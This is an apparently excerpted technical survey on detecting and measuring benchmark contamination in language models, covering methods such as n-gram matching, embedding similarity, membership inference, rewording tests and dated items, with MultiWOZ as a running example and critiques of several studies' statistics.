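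An auditor who has the training data can search it for the wording of test items. The auditor usually puts both texts in lower case, removes punctuation, cuts each test item into overlapping sequences of n words and looks for those sequences in the training text. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI used 13-word sequences and, roughly, treated an item as possibly leaked if any of its sequences also occurred in the training text. Items shorter than 13 words had to match in full.

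An item of L words contains L − n + 1 sequences of n words, so a 20-word question has eight sequences of 13 words. All eight include the tenth word, so changing that word hides the copy. With eight-word sequences, the same question has 13 sequences, and five still match after the change. Shorter sequences therefore catch more edited copies, but they also match more stock phrases and quotations unrelated to the test.

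MultiWOZ is awkward to search this way. The request "i need a train to ely on friday" has only eight words, and anybody might write it. A distinctive 13-word sequence would often have to span several lines of the conversation, and some copies put speaker names or labels between the lines, which would break the match unless an auditor removed them first.

When the training data are secret, an auditor can search the web for test items instead. Reddy and Karmakar did this for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They took nine questions per subject, 513 in all. For each question, they searched for the first 150 characters and collected excerpts from the top five results. They flagged a question if the excerpts contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the right answer.

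This flagged 13.8% of the questions. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 93%. Reddy and Karmakar treat the overall figure as a lower bound on how many questions are on the web. It isn't a lower bound on how many a particular model trained on, because a page may have gone online after the model was trained, or the developer may have filtered it out.

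Even exact matching helps only if someone runs it on every training dataset. Olmo 3's developers tried to remove test items, but the ZebraLogic puzzles remained in the fine-tuning data word for word.

### Matching by meaning

To find reworded copies, an auditor can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a test item with list u and a training text with list v, the usual measure of closeness is

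cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The auditor ranks the training texts by this score and then checks whether the closest ones have the same content. This method requires the training data, as word matching does, but takes far more computing.

Spiesberger and colleagues applied it to a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pre-training data and to all of its fine-tuning data. For two programming benchmarks, they took the 100 closest training texts for each test problem and had a language model judge whether each text was a semantic duplicate (equivalent or nearly equivalent in content). They checked the closest matches for the other two benchmarks separately.

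| Benchmark | Test items | What the training data contained |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, short Python exercises | 257 | Semantic duplicates of 100% of the items, but no exact copies |
| CodeForces, programming contest problems | 468 | Semantic duplicates of 77.5% |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 1,000 | Exact copies of at least 49.5% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | No duplicates |

They consider the CodeForces figure a low estimate because they searched only part of the data. But any false matches accepted by the judge would make it too high. Suppose the judge wrongly accepted 1% of the pairs, with independent errors. A problem with no real duplicates would then have a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of at least one false match among its 100 texts. Counting only the single closest text, which leaves much less room for such errors, lowers the share of problems with a duplicate from 77.5%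 to 28.4%.

The judge's standard may also have been loose, since texts could qualify even if they covered only part of a problem. For MBPP, Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given exercise. At that rate, duplicates of the 257 exercises would make up about 10% of the training texts, unless many texts duplicate several exercises, which is possible because the exercises are very basic.

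A semantic duplicate also doesn't have to come from a leak, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Two people can independently write an exercise about finding the largest number in a list. Similarly, a search for sentences that mean the same as "i need a train to ely on friday" would probably find many train enquiries unrelated to MultiWOZ. A match with a whole conversation and its dialogue state would be much better evidence of a leak.

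### Unusually high probability

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. If the tokens of a test item are x₁ to x_T, the auditor can compute

average log-probability = (1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and flag items that score above some threshold. This requires the probabilities but not the training data. Many commercial services restrict access to them.

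Predictable text can get a high score even if the model wasn't trained on it. Almost any model will give a high score to a MultiWOZ clerk's line such as "thank you, have a great day." Min-K% tries to correct for this by averaging only the least probable tokens, on the theory that text outside the training data will contain a few very improbable ones. The zlib method instead compares the model's score with how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text, so that repetitive text counts for less.

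Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that it does little better than chance on real pre-training data. A large model is typically trained on most of its text only about once, so a single item has little effect on the model. Membership is also hard to determine because a conversation that was never in the data may share many phrases with ones that were.

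Pooling the items of a whole dataset gives a stronger signal. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with known training data. They measured the AUC, here the chance that a dataset from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so guessing would give 50%. The AUC was 75.7% for average probability, 78.5% for Min-K% and 89.6% for zlib. Lau and colleagues ran the same three methods on a partly different set of models and datasets and got 58.5%, 59.9% and 75.9%, so the first two came close to guessing.

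### Completing a hidden part

An auditor who can see only a model's answers can show it part of a test item and ask for the rest, which must be hard to guess. The booking reference numbers that clerks give in MultiWOZ, such as "hyedh905", are good candidates because eight letters or digits allow about 2.8 trillion combinations. If the numbers are random, a model that completes several of them without web access has almost certainly trained on the conversations or on texts that quote them.

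A model's failure to complete test items would prove much less than success would. Balloccu and colleagues note that some services block output that closely repeats training text, and that training on an item can help a model without enabling it to recite the item.

Reddy and Karmakar tried two versions of this test on their 513 MMLU questions. In one, they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was right and asked it to restore the hidden text. In the other, they hid the longest word in the question. These are the results for four of the six models:

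| Model | Wrong option restored exactly | At least half of its words restored | Missing word restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 37.6% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9% | 43.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 42.7% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |

They flagged a question if the model restored the missing word or at least half of the hidden option. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions, and they conclude that the models have memorised the vast majority of them. The evidence doesn't support this. They compare the results for missing words with a chance rate of about 0.002%, which assumes the model picks at random from the whole vocabulary. But most people could fill the gap in "i need a ___ to ely on friday". Hidden options can be guessable too. Some MMLU questions offer the four combinations of "true" and "false", so the three visible options reveal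 the fourth. A better baseline would be the same test on questions written after the models were trained.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 look like a measurement error. The model restored none of the missing words, while every other model restored at least half. In a related test, it answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy and Karmakar suggest that it stores the ideas in the questions but not their wording. A simpler explanation is that R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the scoring program may have compared that reasoning, or an unfinished answer, with the hidden text. A long passage would also be more likely to contain half of an option's words, which would fit the 76.6%.

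In this kind of test, a correct completion from a reasoning model is weaker evidence of recall, because the model may have worked out the hidden part from the rest of the question.

#### Rewording the question

A model that recognises a test item by its wording should do worse when the wording changes. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite another 100 MMLU questions in two ways. The six models' average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on ordinary paraphrases, and 54.5% on versions that described the key people or things instead of naming them.

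The score falls by 7.0 points on the indirect versions, but the breakdown by subject shows a fall of 11.5 points for the same comparison. Both tables give the same reworded score but different original scores (61.5% and 66.0%), with no explanation. Indirect questions are also harder, because the model first has to work out what they refer to.

Science and technology ranked first for contamination in two of Reddy and Karmakar's three tests, the web search and the hidden-text test. In the third, rewording lowered scores most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, and by only 5.1 points in mathematics. Reddy and Karmakar nevertheless argue that all three methods agree on which subject categories are most contaminated.

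### Comparing answers with and without similar examples

Zawalski and colleagues developed a method that uses each model as its own baseline. Applied to MultiWOZ, it would work as follows:

1. Give the model a test conversation and record the average log-probability of its tokens.
2. Put another MultiWOZ conversation in front of it and record the average for the original conversation again.
3. Repeat this for every conversation and count how often the extra one lowered the score.

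If Δ(xᵢ) is the change for conversation i, the contamination score over N conversations is

S = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0]

The extra conversation should usually raise the probabilities if a model has never trained on MultiWOZ, because the model can learn from it how the clerks talk and what a booking looks like. A model that has trained on the dataset has already learned these patterns, and the extra text may interfere with what it has memorised.

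The method reached an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for zlib. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, the scores for those datasets rose above 90%. They recommend treating scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, so the researchers also advise comparing several models on the same dataset.

A high score doesn't show that the test items themselves were in the training data. After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a model also scored high on MMLU questions it had not trained on. This seriously limits the method on MultiWOZ, because a model trained only on the training conversations would probably score high on the test conversations too. The method can suggest that a model was trained on some of the dataset, but it can't distinguish legitimate training from contamination.

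#### An audit that uses only answers

Lau and colleagues adapted this idea for models that don't reveal probabilities. They give the model the beginning of a text and ask for the next token, once with similar texts from the same dataset in front and once without. The extra text doesn't affect whether the prediction is right at most positions. They count the positions where it turns a right prediction wrong or a wrong one right. The score is the share of these changes that go from right to wrong.

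In one example, a patent text from a model's training data, the extra text spoiled 11 predictions and corrected two, for a score of 85% (11/13). In a newer patent text, it spoiled one and corrected 10, for a score of 9% (1/11).

Only about 10% of positions change, so testing every position would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues test 16 positions per text, choosing tokens that also occur in the same order in the extra texts. With 100 texts and two queries per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 queries.

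On 11 older open models, the average AUC was 95.2%, compared with 56.2% to 73.2% for three earlier methods that also use only answers. Fine-tuning the models for conversation mostly left the result unchanged. However, the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so some of the separation could come from other differences between old and new text.

Lau and colleagues' audit failed on all five frontier models they tried. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, datasets that were probably in the training data scored about the same as datasets from 2026. Lau and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' strength, because a model that already predicts familiar kinds of text almost perfectly leaves few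 positions where extra text can change its predictions. A low score for such a model is therefore not evidence that its training data was free of test items.

The methods differ in what an auditor needs and in what a positive result can show:

| Method | What it needs | What a positive result suggests | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching word sequences | Training data | The text was there | Misses reworded copies |
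| Matching by meaning | Training data | Equivalent content was there | Counts similar texts written independently |
| High probability | Token probabilities | The text is familiar | Flags text that is easy to predict |
| Completing a hidden part | Answers only | The model can recite the item | Misses items it can't recite, and accepts good guesses |
| Rewording | Answers only | The model relies on the wording | The new wording may be harder |
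| Similar examples, with probabilities | Token probabilities | The model knows this dataset or related ones | Can't separate training items from test items |
| Similar examples, with answers only | Answers that continue a given text | The model knows this dataset or related ones | Breaks down on strong models |

### MultiWOZ in language models' training data

ChatGPT is the best-documented case. In *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking*, Heck, Lubis and colleagues (2023) ran all 1,000 test conversations of MultiWOZ 2.1 through its web interface in January 2023, describing the slots in plain language and giving no labelled examples. ChatGPT's joint goal accuracy was 31.5%, compared with almost 60% for the best trackers trained on the dataset. They caution that because MultiWOZ is free and widely used, nobody can guarantee that ChatGPT had not already been exposed to at least some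 details of it.

ChatGPT made mistakes that a model reciting memorised labels would have avoided. It missed about 28% of the values that a clerk had offered and the user had accepted, and it occasionally wrote "high-end" where the label is "expensive". But it could still have trained on the conversations without remembering their labels.

Running the experiment sent the test set to OpenAI. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* lists more than 95% of the test sets of versions 2.1 and 2.4 as exposed this way, along with 5% to 50% of version 2.2. The versions differ mainly in their labels, so exposing the conversations in one version largely exposes those in the others. *A Preliminary Evaluation of ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue Understanding* (2023) also describes giving ChatGPT MultiWOZ conversations one turn at a time.

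These figures show what researchers submitted, which OpenAI may or may not have trained on. The conversations from the 2023 experiment include ChatGPT's own answers, many of them wrong, so they could teach a model the dataset's wording and typical requests but would be a poor source for the correct labels. A public copy of MultiWOZ with its labels would be much more useful for training. Such copies have been online long enough that most models trained on large amounts of web text were probably trained on at least one.

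For models with public training data, an auditor can check this directly. Dokme and Heck tested OLMo models, among others, on MultiWOZ in 2026, and OLMo's developers publish their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for four other benchmarks. Searching it for MultiWOZ's reference numbers would be easy, because each number is a short, distinctive string that stays the same through most changes of format. If the auditor found a match, they could read the surrounding text to see whether the labels were there too.

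### What "unseen" can mean for a language model

Researchers often describe tests of language models on MultiWOZ as zero-shot. *Towards LLM-driven Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) treats any evaluation of ChatGPT as inherently so. In the 2023 paper, Heck and colleagues define the term by comparing the set of slots in the test, S, with the set of slots in training, S′. A test is zero-shot if the two have nothing in common:

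S ∩ S′ = ∅

They take S′ to be empty for ChatGPT because nobody tuned it specifically to track dialogue states. But if its training text from the web included labelled MultiWOZ conversations, S′ was not empty, and the test was zero-shot only in that the prompt contained no examples.

The term "unseen value" is also hard to apply to large language models. With a small tracker, anyone can check whether a value occurs in the training set. But every large language model's training text includes the name "cambridge", as well as Ely, Fresno and the Grand Hyatt. If "unseen" meant absent from all of a model's training text, only invented names and places that opened after its training would qualify, and nobody could confirm even those if the training data were secret.

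For a language model, it makes more sense to ask whether the conversation and its dialogue state are new as a pair. For example, an auditor could take a test conversation in which a user is travelling to Cambridge and change the destination to Norwich in every line and in the label. The model knows both names, but it hasn't seen this conversation paired with Norwich. A model that reads the conversation will answer "norwich", while one that recalls the original may answer "cambridge". Since "cambridge" is also a likely guess, conversations with rarer original destinations would make a better test. If a model often returned the original destinations after the auditor had removed them, that would be good evidence that it had trained on those conversations.

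## Estimating the score gained from exposure, and writing fresh test items

A copy of a test item in a model's training data may have added nothing to its score. The model might have answered correctly without the copy, or it might have retained too little of it to use. To find out, an auditor needs two scores on the same items:

exposure effect = score of the model trained on the items − score of the same model trained without them

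For a finished commercial model, there is normally no score from a version trained without exposure to the test, because retraining a large model just to check a benchmark would cost far too much. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of exposure by training smaller models that differ only in whether they saw the test, or by writing new test items and comparing a model's scores on the old and new ones.

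### Training models with known exposure

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, ran such an experiment on machine translation, with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They searched the training text for test sentences, found about 10% of them there, and dropped those from the test. They then trained a clean model of each size on 325 billion tokens. They made the exposed models by continuing training from earlier saved versions of the clean ones, with test sentences mixed in. This cut the computation needed by more than half and kept each pair identical up to the branching point.

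They scored the models in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. When the training text contained test sentences and their translations, scores rose by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Some of this gain could be real learning, since test sentences are useful training data. But on the following year's test, which the models had not trained on, the average gain was up to 26 points smaller, so most of the improvement in the worst cases was inflation.

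Training on the sentences or the translations alone raised scores only a little. If dialogue state tracking works the same way, a web page that prints MultiWOZ conversations without their dialogue states would inflate scores much less than a full copy of the dataset. But keeping the labels in a separate file may not prevent inflation. When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted sentences and translations as separate texts, scores rose less than with matched pairs but more than with translations alone.

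Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other trained on the same text with added passages, including items from tests such as MMLU and WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles. The researchers chose at random how many times to insert each item, from 0 to 256, so items with many copies were no easier on average than items with none. This avoids the problem of comparing naturally common items with rare ones, which may differ in difficulty.

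*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of the score gained from exposure to a single fact. Singh built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values to fill in. An invented registry determines which value is right, so a model can't find it by reasoning. For each model and programming language, Singh then trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model. One adapter trained on the registry entries for half of the tasks and the other on the entries for the rest. Every task thus has a score with exposure and a score without it, so the two groups can't differ in difficulty.

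Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, as one would expect from guessing among four values. With exposure, it was 28.1% to 35.7%, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points. If a model either recalls the entry or guesses, and k is the share of entries it recalls, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 25%

which puts k between 4% and 14%. That is low for facts that each appeared in 64 training examples. However, Singh ran the adapters at settings of 0.28 to 0.44 on a strength scale, and a stronger setting would probably have produced a larger gain. The experiment shows that exposure alone can raise a score, but the size of the gain tells us little about how much any real benchmark has leaked.

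### Copies, model size and corpus size

The number of copies needed depends on the kind of answer. In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to rank one option above a few others, so slight memorization can be enough. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens scored higher on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA after a single copy.

Models need far more exposure to test items before they can write out long solutions to them. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 344 million parameters on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Accuracy stayed close to that of models trained without the test set when there were 10 copies or fewer, but rose almost to the maximum with about 100.

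These are large amounts of test data for such small models. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens and the test set has 1.4 million, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text. All the passages inserted into the smaller Hubble corpus, including the test items, made up 0.08% of that corpus.

Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is low when a model gives the reference solutions a high probability. One copy lowered almost every model's loss below the level they estimate a clean model could reach with unlimited computing power. They extrapolated that level from five small models, so it is uncertain. But the result shows that copies can affect a model's probabilities well before they affect its score.

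The same number of copies has less effect in a larger body of text. Wei and colleagues inserted the same items into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly every task. If only the number of copies per token mattered, 64 copies in 100 billion tokens would have the same effect as 9,600 copies in Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens. This overestimates the copies needed, because larger models memorise an item from fewer copies. In the translation experiment, the average inflation was 2.5 times as large for the 8-billion-parameter model as for the smaller one.

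The strongest models don't necessarily have the most inflated scores. As with the tracker that guesses "cambridge", memory adds (1 − r)g to a score, where r is the share of items a model gets right without memory and g is the chance that memory supplies the answer otherwise. A larger model may have a higher g but also a higher r. A weak model with r = 50% and g = 20% gains 10 points from memory, while a strong one with r = 95% and g = 80% gains 4.

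A model also seems to need some ability before it can use what it has seen. Kocyigit and colleagues inserted translations from Wolof, a language they had deliberately left out of the rest of the training text. Even with 100 copies, the larger model's score rose only from 1.5 to 1.8 BLEU.

### What later training does

The effect of early exposure fades as training continues. In one case from the translation study, inserting 100 copies early in training produced a spike of about 70 BLEU points, which shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. At the end of training, the smaller Hubble model showed no measurable memorization of passages that had appeared only in the first quarter.

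The two studies differ on the worst timing. Hubble models memorised most when the passages came in the last quarter of training, whereas the translation models scored highest when the copies were spread out. This may be because the late copies were more concentrated in the translation study. Hubble's covered a quarter of the training run, while the translation study inserted them around a single point, where a limit on the size of each update may have weakened their effect. Spread-out copies are more realistic for web data, because developers usually shuffle their training text.

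Fine-tuning can lower an inflated score. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's official training problems. This raised the probabilities that models assigned to the test solutions if their pre-training data contained fewer than 10 copies of the test, but lowered them if it contained more than 10. Fine-tuning still helped in 14 of 17 cases on versions of the test problems with new numbers. The models apparently became slightly better at this kind of mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorised.

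Long memorised answers are also harder to reproduce exactly. If a model reproduces each token of a memorised solution correctly 99% of the time, it reproduces 100 tokens without error 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 400 tokens only 2% of the time. Models usually choose each token with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little exposure. A dialogue state is much shorter than a worked solution, perhaps 30 tokens, so neither length nor randomness would do much to stop a model from reproducing memorised MultiWOZ answers.

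### Does exposure to one item help with another?

Shared slot values are a form of partial overlap, in which a new test conversation mentions a hotel, for example, that also appears in the training set. Removing exact copies of test conversations from the training set does not remove this overlap, so it matters whether language models gain anything from it.

The Hubble results suggest that training on some items from a test does very little to raise a model's score on the rest. Wei and colleagues compared models on test items randomly left out of training. Models that had trained on other items from the same tests did no better than clean models, apart from small gains on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on some versions of HellaSwag. They did slightly worse on WinoGrande.

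WinoGrande contains pairs of sentences that differ by a word or so and have opposite answers. In an example from an older test of the same type, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big or too small. "It" refers to the trophy if the word is "big" and to the suitcase if the word is "small". Models that had trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on its twin than on other unseen items, so the exposure didn't teach them the skill. They probably repeated the answer they had learned for the first sentence, much as the tracker in an earlier example answered "cambridge" when the user wanted to go to New York.

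Exposure did not carry over well between formats either. Models trained on WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions did worse on the fill-in-the-blank versions as the number of copies rose. A model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions couldn't answer the originals.

The results were different for facts about named people. Wei and colleagues also inserted short biographies, in one version wording every copy differently. Given only a person's name, the larger model recovered details more often after training on these paraphrases than after training on identical copies, at least when there were many copies. Similarly, in *LeakScale*, Singh found gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points even after restructuring the tasks, because every version depended on the same registry entry. By contrast, the gains on MATH disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, even though the answers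 stayed the same.

#### Gains on the other half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues found much more carry-over when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) on half of a benchmark and scored it on both halves. The rise in score on the half left out of training is the gain that both halves share. The difference between the two halves' scores after training is the extra gain from training on those particular items.

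| Training data | Before | Trained half | Other half | Shared gain in points | Extra gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 21.3 | 0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 2.4 | 14.2 |
| MBPP, equivalent exercises | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 7.2 | 1.5 |

On MuSR's murder mysteries, nearly all of the gain was shared. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied exercises. The two halves of MBPP already differed by about 6 points before training, so the smaller differences in the last two rows mean little.

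The improvement on MuSR was narrow. Accuracy on another set of detective puzzles, True Detective, hardly changed (28.3% before and 27.7% after). Fine-tuning on texts that an embedding model rated as similar to MuSR, but that weren't copies of its mysteries, also had almost no effect.

The disagreement with Hubble looks smaller once one compares what the models trained on:

| | Hubble | Fine-tuned Olmo 3 |
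|---|---|---|
| Stage of training | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
| Share of the data | At most 0.08% for all inserted text | Apparently all of it |
| Content of each example | A question and its answer | A question and a worked answer from a stronger model |
| Similarity of the test items | Mostly varied questions and sentences | One program generated the plots of all the MuSR mysteries |

A model can learn to solve mysteries of a given design from a few hundred worked solutions to mysteries of that design, but probably not from bare answers scattered through billions of tokens of other text. The worked solutions themselves seem to matter, since Spiesberger and colleagues got better results with a stronger model as the teacher.

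They also tried a smaller dose, replacing 5% of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with rewritten MuSR mysteries:

| Model | Clean fine-tuning | With 5% rewritten mysteries, trained half | With 5% rewritten mysteries, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 50.0% | 66.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 | 53.6% | 65.6% | 52.0% |

The gains on the trained half are clear. On the other half, Olmo 3 gained 4.4 points and Qwen3 lost 1.6. With only 125 mysteries in each half, the standard error of a score is about 4.5 points, so these changes are no real evidence that the gains carried over. Spiesberger and colleagues call the dose realistic, but they took the rate from MBPP and had found no duplicates of MuSR in the training data.

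The score a model gains from exposure to MultiWOZ's training conversations probably depends on how it was trained on them. If a few copies were scattered through its pre-training text, they shouldn't help much with the test conversations, except by supplying facts about places, such as which area a restaurant is in. If a developer fine-tuned the model on labelled conversations, it could learn the labellers' habits and the usual combinations of slots, which would help with every test conversation. No one seems to have tested either case on MultiWOZ with a current model.

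### Comparing old test items with new ones

An auditor who can't train a model can still write new items. A lower score on them may reflect lost memory, but it may also mean that the new items are harder. A model that has never trained on the old items can separate the two, because its own fall measures difficulty alone:

estimated inflation = (old − new) for the model under test − (old − new) for a clean model

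Conversely, one can compare how far the same models' scores fall on an exposed test and on an unexposed one. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) provide the data for this in *WinoWhat*. They rewrote WinoGrande's validation sentences so that the blank comes at the end, and all ten models in their main comparison scored lower on the new versions. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%.

They also rewrote 100 sentences from each of two other sets. WinoGrande's test set has private labels, so models are unlikely to have trained on the answers. The older Winograd Schema Challenge has been online since 2012, and one public training corpus contains 58% of it. Averaging their results over the ten models gives:

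| Test | Original wording | Rewritten | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande validation set | 68.7% | 59.4% | 9.3 |
| WinoGrande test set, private labels | 67.9% | 58.5% | 9.4 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 81.9% | 58.0% | 23.9 |

Scores fell by almost the same amount on the validation set as on the set with private labels, so memorized answers explain little or none of the drop. Results from the Pythia models support this. Their training corpus contains none of the validation sentences, but the largest model's score still fell from 63% to 52%.

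A change in scoring may be responsible. The program compared the probabilities of the words after the blank for the original sentences, but the probabilities of the two options for the rewritten ones. Gevers and colleagues suspect that the second method measures the skill better.

The score on the Winograd challenge fell by about 14 points more, which might be because of exposure or because the original sentences were easier for other reasons, such as words that hint at the answer. All three rewritten sets ended up at about the same score, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the set with the highest original score dropped the most.

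Writing new, equivalent test items avoids reusing old sentences. The best-known example is GSM1k, a private counterpart from 2024 to GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that accuracy can fall by up to 13% on a clean test for model families such as Mistral. That figure is the largest drop rather than a typical one, and it comes from models that are now old. The drop measures inflation only to the extent that the new problems were as hard as the old ones.

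### Items dated after the training data

Tests such as LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, record when each item first appeared. If a model does better on problems published before its training data ended than on later ones, the earlier problems may have been in its training data. This comparison requires a reliable end date for the training data, but not access to the data itself.

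Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, showed that the result depends heavily on how the questions are written. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers covering 26 months and had a language model write 1,643 questions that take several steps to solve. The scores of eight models did not fall after their cutoff dates, and were on average 2.2 points higher on questions from the later papers (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8).

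They then blanked out terms in the abstracts of such papers and asked models to fill them in. This time the scores did fall:

| Model | Source of the abstracts | Change after the cutoff, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Earlier collection of mathematics papers | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Earlier collection of mathematics papers | −3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Earlier collection of mathematics papers | −3.5 |
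| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 400 papers from the new collection | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 400 papers from the new collection | −1.5 |
| o4-mini | 400 papers from the new collection | −0.7 |

The last three changes are weak evidence. Five blanks per abstract give about 2,000 answers. If half come from each side of the cutoff, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. The contrast between the two kinds of question is therefore less certain for the newer models than for the older ones.

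Rewriting had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored clearly lower on problems from after their cutoff dates. Zhang and colleagues had a language model change the text of 400 problems while keeping their solutions valid, and the drop disappeared. On questions about dated events from Wikipedia, rewriting only reduced GPT-4o mini's drop, from 7.6 points to 5.0.

To find out why, they chose 40 papers that Olmo 2, whose training data are public, had trained on. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. Olmo 2 had trained on the source paper in both cases, but the paper had much less influence on its answers to the model-written questions.

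This mainly weakens date-based evidence that a model hasn't seen the test. If scores don't fall after the cutoff, the model may still have trained on the earlier material, as Zhang and colleagues stress. A fall is still a reason for suspicion, although later problems may also be harder or cover newer subjects. The result is more encouraging for repairing tests, since rewriting may remove the advantage of recall, though not reliably. In *LeakScale*, the gain survived rewording because the answer depended on a fact the model had memorised.

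An auditor could apply this to MultiWOZ by having people write new conversations about restaurants that opened after a model's training data ended. The fall in score would then combine the effects of new names and new conversations, so the auditor would also need new conversations about the old restaurants for comparison.

### Private, renewed and unreadable test sets

A private test set keeps its items off the web, but as Al-Lawati and colleagues point out, outsiders then can't check the results. They can't check the labels either. Researchers corrected MultiWOZ four times because anyone could read its conversations and notice wrong labels. A private MultiWOZ might still have its original errors, which in version 2.1 lowered one tracker's score by 17 points.

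Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing a test without the text of its questions. They would instead release the numbers that a language model computes for each token of a question and uses to write the answer. A model could write an answer from these numbers, but a developer couldn't use them for ordinary training, which requires the text. The test's answers would stay readable so that anyone could score the output.

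One model's numbers don't work in another, so every test would need translating between models. Translation errors would lower some models' scores more than others, which would distort the comparison. The numbers may also be easy to turn back into text. In a standard design, the numbers from the model's first layer depend only on each token and its position, so anyone with a copy of the model could work out the tokens one by one. The proposal would need further protection against this. It also suits MultiWOZ especially badly, because the answers would be readable, and they are dialogue states, which reveal most of what the user asked for.

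Renewing a test regularly is more practical, and it has become cheap. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that updates a test of how well models answer questions about images. The program finds recent images, writes questions and checks the answers with software tools. An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. The new version has 5,900 questions.

Scores from different versions are hard to compare. Across six models, average scores on the old and new versions had a correlation of 0.89, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.99. When Liu and colleagues compared the models' scores on each task separately, the correlation was only 0.52. The new version may therefore rank models roughly as the old one did overall, but differ on which tasks each model does well.

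Writing test items automatically also introduces errors. A manual check found 96% of the answers correct, which implies more than 200 wrong ones in the full set. The top two models are only 0.06 points apart, so a few corrections could reverse their order.

Running a few unchanged models on every version of the test would help, because any change in their scores must come from changes to the test. This works only while the models remain available. Zhang and colleagues could repeat the LiveCodeBench comparison on only two of the original models, because developers had withdrawn the others.

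Some tests need renewing even if no model has trained on them. Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Age* that a considerable share of the questions in widely used tests of factual knowledge have out-of-date answers. Dialogue state tracking largely avoids this problem because the right answer depends on what the user asked for, and stays the same even if a restaurant later closes.

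Olmo 3's developers reported ZebraLogic scores of 18% after the first stage of fine-tuning, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the last, whose data contained copied ZebraLogic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably explain the final rise of 4.5 points. However, the score rose by 10.4 points in the second stage, where they found no copies, so ordinary improvement could also account for the final rise. Repeating the last stage without the puzzles would show how much they contributed, and would take far less compute than training the whole model again.
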